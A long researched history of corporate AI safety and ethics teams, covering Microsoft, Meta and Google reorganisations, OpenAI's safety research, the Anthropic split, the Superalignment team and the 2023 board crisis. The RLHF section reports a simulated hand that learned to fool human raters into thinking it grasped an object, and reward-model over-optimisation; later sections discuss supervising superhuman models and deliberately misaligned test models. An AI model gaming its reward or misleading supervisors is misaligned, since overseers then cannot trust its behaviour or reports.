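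The study's researchers contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. One of the study's four authors worked at Google Research. The interviews give a good idea of how the job works, but a sample like this cannot show how common a problem is.

Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff but didn't have to follow their recommendations. Product managers controlled the time and money, and if a change threatened the launch date, they usually said there was no time for it. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive.

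So ethics staff learned to persuade. A woman called Kate in the study very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics", and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. A man called Dave found out who had the most influence on a team before he presented his results. Whether a problem got fixed could depend on who happened to be in the room.

Incentives also worked against responsible AI teams. Companies judged people by figures such as revenue and monthly users, but had no agreed measure of fairness. James, an intern at a company that made its money from engagement, had to look for proof that leaving a harm unaddressed would lose the company more than slowing the platform down, but he never saw any while he was there.

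James also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations annoy most engineers, but they do more damage to someone who relies entirely on a network of colleagues to get things done. Dave left one company because he expected that he would someday have to blow the whistle on a launch and would have no protection if he did. Several interviewees mentioned Gebru as an example of what could happen.

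A small minority described a more formal process, in which their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee had to approve any sensitive use. The interviewees generally liked this, and many wanted ethics reviews to work like their companies' existing privacy and security checks. Most of the others had no such process. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

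### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules and principles, and its Ethics and Society team helped designers apply them. A former employee told the newsletter Platformer that "people would look at the principles" and not know how they applied (*Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*). The team showed them how, and created rules where none existed. It also designed a role-playing game in which product designers imagined the harm their work could do.

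The team was largest in 2020, with about 30 engineers, designers, philosophers and others. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven in a reorganisation, transferring most of the members to other parts of the company. In a meeting, according to a recording obtained by Platformer, corporate vice president John Montgomery said the reason was "very very high" pressure from the chief executive and chief technology officer to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. He declined an employee's request to reconsider, but said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear, because more of its work would now happen within product teams.

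On 6 March 2023 he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. The cut was part of company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people. Microsoft told Platformer that it had spent six years adding people responsible for its AI principles, in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, and that its overall investment in the work was growing. Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft that still worked on AI risks.

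Microsoft still had people working on responsible AI after the layoff, though headlines could easily suggest otherwise. The layoff affected about seven people, less than a quarter of the team at its peak. Microsoft said headcount was growing elsewhere, but that doesn't establish that anyone took over this team's job, and former members thought nobody had.

One of the team's last projects shows how little power it had to enforce its recommendations. In 2022 members tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and found that it could imitate an artist's work almost perfectly from a prompt with just the artist's name and a medium, such as painting. They suggested blocking the names of living artists, or setting up a marketplace that would sell an artist's work to people who searched for it. Employees say Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a handful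 of countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool before the launch to address the concerns in the team's memo. Both statements could be true if Microsoft chose a weaker fix.

### Meta's two teams

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, closed two such groups in 14 months. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to help product teams spot potential harms early. Meta shut it in September 2022, when it had around two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta would move most of them to other roles but had not guaranteed everyone a job. The company said it remained committed to the team's objectives.

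Meta disbanded its separate Responsible AI team in November 2023. It moved most of the members to its Generative AI division, which it had created that February to build products, and others to AI infrastructure, according to Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023). Meta had already laid off some of the team earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*.

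Meta said it wanted to bring the staff closer to "core product development", and it told Computing and other outlets that those who joined Generative AI would keep supporting responsible development across the company. The argument has some merit, because Ali and colleagues' interviewees also said that advice worked best early in a project, and someone who sits with the developers can give it earlier. But the move also put these staff in a division whose purpose was to ship products.

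In 2025 Meta moved to automate much of its risk review for product changes, and reorganised its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Automated review probably suits routine changes, but it would work poorly for cases that no written rule covers, which Microsoft's team handled in its best work.

In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. A delay costs money, so it is better evidence that Meta takes safety seriously than a statement of principles is. It would show that Meta had an independent safety group only if such a group had asked for the delay and had the power to insist on it.

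### Dismissal, dispersal and transfer

The consequences of these events differ a lot, though news reports tend to describe them all as a company getting rid of its ethics team. Gebru, Mitchell and the last seven members of Microsoft's team lost their jobs. When a company dismisses people, it loses their knowledge as well as their objections, and it warns everyone who stays.

Microsoft moved most of its team into product teams in October 2022, and Meta did the same with most of its own in November 2023. People moved this way keep their salaries and may have more influence on individual products. However, each now has a manager with a launch date to meet, and the company may have nobody left whose job is to look at its products as a whole. Outsiders also lose track of them. A company can truthfully say that it still employs these people even if they have spent the past year on something else.

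A company can also transfer a team to an office that handles compliance, policy or abuse. Google did a version of this in January 2024 with its Responsible Innovation team, a group of about 30 that was its main internal watchdog on AI ethics. The team was already part of the compliance office when its founder, Jen Gennai, left the role. Wired's headline was *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, but a Google spokesperson said 90% of the staff had moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, and Wired's sources knew of no layoffs. Staff in an office like this don't report to a product manager, and most of them may stay together, but they can lose contact with the people who build the models and the chance to hear about problems early.

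Google announced in April 2024, in *Building for our AI future*, that it was moving the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". According to reports in August 2026, it was moving Helen King's AI Responsibility team out of Google DeepMind and into Global Affairs. There are reasonable arguments for each move, but anyone who went through both had to rebuild their working relationships twice in under two and a half years.

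## OpenAI's first safety team and the founding of Anthropic

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco. Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, co-chaired it with Elon Musk. Greg Brockman, previously at the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever left Google to lead the research. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported that the backers had committed $1 billion. Much less arrived in the early years. Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

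The founding statement promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the copy that Conn (2015) posted the same day for the Future of Life Institute, in *OpenAI Announced*, it also said AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The page that OpenAI (2015) now hosts has only "as possible", and the reason for the difference is unclear.

### The first safety researchers

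In June 2016 six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. The paper's running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover a mess so that it no longer sees one. The robot can't ask a person about every object it finds, it shouldn't experiment with a wet mop near an electrical socket, and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory. Machine learning researchers could run experiments on these problems, whereas MIRI's agenda was mathematical.

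Amodei joined OpenAI that year, Christiano followed in 2017 and Olah in 2018, so at least four of the six authors eventually worked there. In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which said its primary duty was to humanity. The Charter also said that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it, a commitment that became known as the merge-and-assist clause.

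Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, later described in court a staff meeting at which Musk said that Tesla would soon compete with OpenAI for engineers. When Achiam called Musk's rush towards AGI unsafe and reckless, Musk called him a jackass. The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that Amodei and another colleague then gave Achiam a trophy with a golden jackass on it, engraved "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

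### The capped-profit company

OpenAI (2019) said it would need to invest "billions of dollars" in computing power and staff in the coming years, and announced a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP. The new structure let it give employees something like startup equity. The company had about 100 people working on capabilities, safety and policy at the time.

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch pointed out that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after earning $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected later ones to be lower. A cap this high would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, so until then its investors had much the same reasons to want revenue as any other investors.

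The nonprofit's board kept control of the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only those without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts. All investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost money as a result. These are strong terms, but the announcement includes no rule for who would decide whether an ordinary product launch posed a conflict between investors' interests and the mission.

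In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI would run its work on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft became its preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. OpenAI declined to disclose the cap on Microsoft's returns.

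Brockman was probably right about the contract, but OpenAI still needed a source of money. In March 2019 it said it was focusing only on new technology, not commercial products. By mid-2020 it was selling access to GPT-3, its largest language model.

### How a safety method became a product method

The method that made these models easy to use came out of the safety team. In June 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train an agent on a goal that nobody could easily write down as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The training ran in a loop:

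1. The agent tries things, and the software picks two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long.
2. A person chooses the clip that looks closer to the goal.
3. The choices train a reward model, and the agent learns to earn a high score from it.

If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of *a* and *b*, it predicts that the person will choose the first with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

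The robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. On a set of standard simulated-robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons came close to those trained on the true score. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and gave more mixed results. People looked at less than 1% of what the agents did, and they could be fooled, as when a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

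In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI tried the method on GPT-2, an earlier language model. With 60,000 comparisons the model learned to summarise articles, mostly by copying whole sentences, which was a safe way to satisfy labellers who cared about accuracy. During another run, a coding error flipped the sign of the reward while the researchers slept. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the flipped reward trained the model to write only sexually explicit text.

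Nisan Stiennon and colleagues did much better in 2020 by using posts from Reddit and supervising the labellers more closely. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, and a rough measure of its size) on human feedback. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. But when the researchers trained too hard against the reward model, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

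OpenAI's customers had a related problem with GPT-3, which continued a text instead of following instructions. A request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old could produce a list of similar requests. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and then ranked the model's own answers. The researchers used the rankings to build a reward model, trained the language model to score well on it, and called the result InstructGPT.

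Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. The extra training for the largest version used less than 2% of the computing power needed to train GPT-3. Such a large improvement for so little extra computing was valuable to a company that sells a model, and OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022. It trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it that November.

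InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some respects. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, it made things up about half as often. But it was no less biased. It was also better at doing what users wanted even when the request was harmful, and when someone explicitly asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

This history can be read as a success for safety research. A small team worked on the abstract problem of how to give a machine a goal that people can't specify, and within five years its answer was in a product. Companies adopted the method because it worked, without a regulator forcing them to. It also gave researchers something concrete to study, including how people's approval can be a poor guide.

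The other reading is that the safety team removed the main obstacle to selling language models, and so helped start the race that followed ChatGPT. If having less time before very capable systems arrive increases the danger, this is a large harm to weigh against the benefit of better-behaved chatbots.

Christiano replied to this criticism in a 2023 essay. He argued that imitating good answers would have worked nearly as well commercially, so somebody would soon have built a usable assistant anyway. He also argued that safety researchers needed to get the simple method working before they could move on to harder ones. He may be right that a substitute was close, but in that case the safety team also deserves less credit for making the products better behaved. Nobody knows how many months sooner a usable assistant arrived because of the method. It is much easier to establish that the method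 helped OpenAI's business, which gave the company a strong reason to keep funding it.

### The departure of late 2020

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. They were planning a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". Altman wished them well, and the post quoted Amodei's friendly farewell from a staff meeting earlier that month.

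The meeting seems to have ended less warmly. Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book, told part of the story in The Atlantic in September 2026. According to 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), a Chinese summary of his article, OpenAI removed seven departing employees from the video call just after Jack Clark, its head of policy, had typed that he loved everyone. It also cut off their email and locked their laptops. The group had already been discussing in a secret chat which researchers to take, where to raise money and how many chips to buy. The two sides called their negotiations "The Divorce" and argued over how many employees could leave, how long to ban poaching from each other, who could keep research material, and whether they could criticise each other in public.

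Besides Amodei and Clark, the people who left over that winter included:

- Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, who was vice president of safety and policy
- Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper
- Sam McCandlish, who had worked on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power
- Chris Olah, who led interpretability research
- Ben Mann, Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell.

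Mint's *Why argue with someone you don't trust?* puts the group at eleven people, the Amodeis and nine others. The difference from Roose's count of seven is probably due to timing, because some people left in January or February.

Amodei has given two main reasons for leaving OpenAI. On a podcast covered in NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI*, he said that he and his colleagues believed early on that bigger models would keep getting better, and that OpenAI's leaders had started to agree. He was less convinced that they were serious about building such models "the right way". OpenAI's work on large models was not itself why he left, since he had pushed for it harder than almost anyone. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg there was no point in arguing with someone who doesn't share your vision and whom you don't trust.

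Roose's article gives examples of the loss of trust. Five of his sources said that in 2017 Brockman and Sutskever proposed raising money by auctioning rights to future AGI to governments. Amodei wrote to them that this would worsen an arms race. OpenAI told The Atlantic it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

A later dispute concerned merge-and-assist, a central commitment in the Charter. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, in which 龙 relays Roose's account for a Chinese financial news site, says Amodei wanted to be sure that Microsoft could not veto a future acquisition of OpenAI, since a sale was the most likely way to carry out merge-and-assist. Altman told him Microsoft would not accept this. Amodei also said that Altman had given him a list of customers approved to test GPT-3, and that he later found a longer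 one. If Roose's sources are right about Microsoft, an investor had gained some control over a safety commitment within about a year of its publication, and Amodei, the vice president of research, could not prevent it.

Hao (2025), in *Empire of AI*, describes the split as a fundamental disagreement over how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilisation. Keach Hagey's report for the Wall Street Journal, carried by Mint as *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*, says the split was about power and credit as well as safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* describes the relationship between Brockman and Amodei as especially bad.

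Some sworn evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which a jury found for the company, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. On 1 October 2025, lawyers questioned Sutskever about a memo he had written to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023. In it he complained that Altman had taken no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial copy posted by a forum user, Sutskever says he did not know these conditions precisely, but thought they were unfair overall and that Altman should therefore have rejected them outright.

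Sutskever had been on the other side of this dispute and still had a financial interest in OpenAI, so he is not a neutral witness. But his evidence fits Hagey's account and makes it hard to believe that the safety researchers left purely on principle. It doesn't show that their principles were insincere, because someone who thinks AGI could be catastrophic and distrusts the people building it has a good reason to want their jobs.

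### Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center

The people who left OpenAI set up Anthropic in early 2021 as a public benefit corporation, with Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. In May it announced $124 million in funding, about 70 times the budget AI Impacts had counted for the whole field in 2014. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to AI safety nonprofits, led the round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune funds Open Philanthropy, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

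Several of these investors had been funding safety research as charity, which presumably made them more patient than most. But they were buying shares in a company that planned to train large models, and Anthropic would need far more money than they had invested.

Christiano left OpenAI separately, in January 2021, and didn't join Anthropic. He wanted to spend his time on conceptual and theoretical questions, and founded a nonprofit for this, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), in Berkeley. Its first major report asked how to get a model to tell people what it knows when they can't check the answer. Like MIRI, ARC could do this work without a company's computers. (It later also tested companies' models.)

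### What OpenAI rebuilt

Leike moved from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead OpenAI's alignment work. The split did little harm to the research on human feedback. The InstructGPT paper's first two authors, Ouyang and Jeff Wu, had both worked on the summarisation study and stayed at OpenAI. Christiano and Askell were also authors, although by publication he was at ARC and she was at Anthropic. The method was already public, so those who left could use their skills elsewhere without depriving OpenAI of anything it needed. Anthropic was soon training its own assistant with human feedback.

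Leike's team also continued Christiano's work on supervising tasks too large for one person to check. In 2021 it trained a model to summarise books by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries, so that a person could check each step without reading the book. In 2022 it trained models to criticise summaries, and people who read the criticisms found about 50% more flaws in the summaries.

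OpenAI took longer to rebuild its interpretability work. Olah continued his research at Anthropic, which published a major paper on the inner workings of language models in December 2021. OpenAI kept some of his former colleagues, but its next prominent interpretability result on language models came in May 2023, when it used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual neurons in GPT-2 do. Interpretability had no obvious use in a product at the time, while human feedback was about to make OpenAI's product much better. One split is weak evidence, but this order is consistent with a company first rebuilding the safety work that also earns money.

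The safety staff also lost some authority. By OpenAI's account, Dario Amodei had set the direction of its research together with Sutskever, whereas Leike arrived to run one team. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who is married to Daniela Amodei, left the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2021. In the post that announced Dario Amodei's departure, OpenAI said it would integrate research, product and safety more closely. It made safety a key part of the job of Mira Murati, its new senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, so she was also responsible for the products that a safety objection might delay.

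## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI formed the Superalignment team, led jointly by Jan Leike, who already ran alignment research, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. Sutskever's appointment gave safety research a much more senior leader, who also sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company. Most of Leike's earlier team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

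The team worked on superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that such systems could arrive this decade and could cause human extinction, and that OpenAI had no way to control them. They did not expect reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to work on these systems, because it depends on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years.

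Leike and Sutskever planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Other AI systems would help people judge its output during training, and automated searches would look for problems in its behaviour and internal workings. The team would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to check that its tests caught them. The difficulty was that people would have to trust the first automated researcher before it had solved anything. Leike and Sutskever were betting that a system at roughly human level would still be simple enough to check.

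### The 20% pledge

OpenAI worded its promise of computing power in two ways on the same page. At the top, it said it was starting a new team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many other teams to contribute. Anyone who read only the top would assume that the computing power belonged to the new team, but the later passage allowed for other teams to use some of it.

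Both versions covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Because the company was growing fast, a pledge of "20%" could shrink to a very small share of its capacity without anyone breaking it. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the pledge would come to 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. Once the company held 300 units, those 5 would be less than 2% of its capacity.

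OpenAI also never settled the schedule for providing the computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said the team did not know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

### Weak models supervising strong ones

The team's best-known paper came out in December 2023. It dealt with how people could supervise a system smarter than they are, which was hard to study because no such system existed. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superintelligence:

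1. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. It made mistakes.
2. They trained the large model, the "student", on these flawed labels.
3. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do at best. They called this the ceiling.

They then measured how much of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling the student had closed:

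performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap, a score of 50%. A score of zero means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it did as well as the ceiling model despite being trained on the supervisor's flawed labels.

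A student model can beat the teacher whose answers it is learning to copy because a large model often already has the relevant knowledge from its earlier training on text. The labels then only have to indicate which task it should do. The teacher's particular mistakes can also be harder to learn than the task itself. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied those mistakes less often than smaller ones did.

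The team tested models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest of them took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even against the label |
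| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Going through models of intermediate size, each teaching the next |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the task's text without labels, though a large gap remained |

The confidence method had the most striking result, raising the typical recovery on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor, and on some question sets it had little effect or made results worse.

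The ChatGPT task matters most for safety because it amounts to training the reward model in RLHF. Ordinary training worked worst on this task, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They described their own methods as proofs of concept, since none worked in every setting.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder than the version it tested. A future model will probably know a lot about how people think, so it could find human errors easy to imitate, whereas GPT-4 had little reason to learn the errors of a small model. GPT-4 had also read a great deal of text by people who could already do the tasks it was tested on, but no such text will exist for tasks that require knowledge no human has.

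The experiment measured accuracy and did not test a student that was trying to mislead its supervisor, so Kahn's later description of it as getting a weaker model to control a stronger one is too generous. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical bounds on the student's errors and traces the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to do well on new examples, its confidence has to match how often it is right, and too much training on its labels harms the student. Burns and colleagues had already seen this harm in practice when the models were far apart in size. The student often improved at first and then got worse before it had gone through the data once.

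### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023, a few weeks before the paper appeared, Sutskever and three other directors of the nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The others were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but explained little else in public. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

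The directors had the legal power to do this, and Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion earlier that year, had no seat on the board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that choosing and assessing the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important duties, and that a board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony was fairly conventional.

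The directors could not make anyone stay. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees into a new subsidiary, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go there unless the directors resigned. Many of them had money at stake, because OpenAI had reportedly been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. They may also have been loyal to Altman, or angry that nobody would explain the decision. It isn't possible to tell from the letter alone how much each motive mattered.

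Sutskever signed it too. He later testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). The remaining directors briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, putting Dario Amodei and his colleagues in charge of the company they had left three years earlier. Sutskever told the court he was "not excited" about the idea (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026).

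Altman returned after five days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats, as Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, pointed out in a letter to him. The fourth, D'Angelo, stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried at the time that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

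If the directors had refused to give in, OpenAI would have kept its mission and legal structure but probably lost most of its staff to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have overruled them. So even directors who cared only about safety had a reason to give in. Their legal control was of limited use against staff who could leave together and an investor ready to hire them.

### What the directors knew

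Toner testified that Altman's dismissal had no single cause. She described a "pattern of behavior" that involved his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, and that concerns about product safety had not driven the decision. It found that they had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it.

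The dispute still had a lot to do with safety, because the directors depended on managers for their information. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice. Toner had already given an example in a 2024 interview, saying the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

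Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he wrote a memo in 2023 that was 52 pages long by his account and described a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

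Altman denied the charge. He told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and attributed some of the trouble to misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Sutskever and Murati had reasons to be hostile, since both had founded competing companies. But Sutskever also estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he stood to lose a great deal by damaging it. Four people who had worked closely with Altman gave similar accounts under oath, which makes it hard to explain the whole affair as a misunderstanding.

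The evidence about particular safety reviews is weaker. Musk's lawyer claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Assuming the claim was true, Schizer said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He had no firsthand knowledge of the release.

### The departures of May 2024

Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman's reinstatement, though he did not formally leave until May 2024. According to some reports, he was still leading the Superalignment team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and played no part in directing it.

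Leike resigned within days of Sutskever's announcement and explained why in a series of posts on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". For months, his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* summarises his complaint as a lack of both resources and say over the company's work. Disagreements about this had brought him to a "breaking point".

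At the end of the thread, he told OpenAI's employees that he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed, and that he was counting on them (quoted in Goldman, 2024).

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as its models improved. In their reply, they favoured "rigorous testing" and "harmony of safety and capabilities", which Kahn read as a shift from theories about future models towards testing models in development. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they also wrote that they did not yet know when they would meet their safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

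Altman and Brockman's reply did not address the reason the Superalignment team existed, which was that its leaders expected ordinary testing to fail once people could no longer judge the results. There is a decent argument for testing existing models, and the team had run its own experiments on them too.

OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. It had lasted ten months of its planned four years. (Campbell's testimony puts the closure at the end of 2024, but news reports from May show that she had the date wrong.)

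### How much computing power the team got

A few days later Kahn reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given the team the computing power it promised. They said the team got far less than 20% from the regular budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others helped make the decisions. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

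Five of the sources said the shortages got worse after the board crisis because, with Sutskever gone, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortages had been there from the start. Both accounts could be true, but if the shortages started that early, even Sutskever, a co-founder with a seat on the board, had not been able to get the team what it needed.

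Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their vested equity. Their comparison with 20% is also weak evidence, because only about a fifth of the pledged computing power would have been due by May 2024 if OpenAI had meant to provide it evenly over time. The repeated refusals are better evidence, because a company that meant to keep its promise would presumably have welcomed requests from the team it had set up to use the computing power, or at least told the team when to expect it.

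OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. That July, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its computing it was giving to safety. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. On 1 August Altman posted that the company had committed at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company" and had said so the previous July.

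Altman was partly right, because the original announcement expected other teams to contribute. But the longer version of the pledge was about aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI had said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. Under Altman's version, computing power used to make ChatGPT refuse harmful requests could count towards the 20%. He also left out the words "secured to date", which made his promise sound larger than the original, and he didn't say how much OpenAI had used so far. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to be keeping its promise, even though the team has been gone since 2024.

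### The people and papers that remained

Leike joined Anthropic that month to lead similar research, and Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence. Several of their former colleagues later followed Leike. Others stayed at OpenAI, which said it was distributing the team's work across the company.

The losses went beyond one team. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had recently left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (August 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He was no longer at the company, and the total depends on whom he counted, but a starting point of 30 is believable because the Superalignment team had about 25 people.

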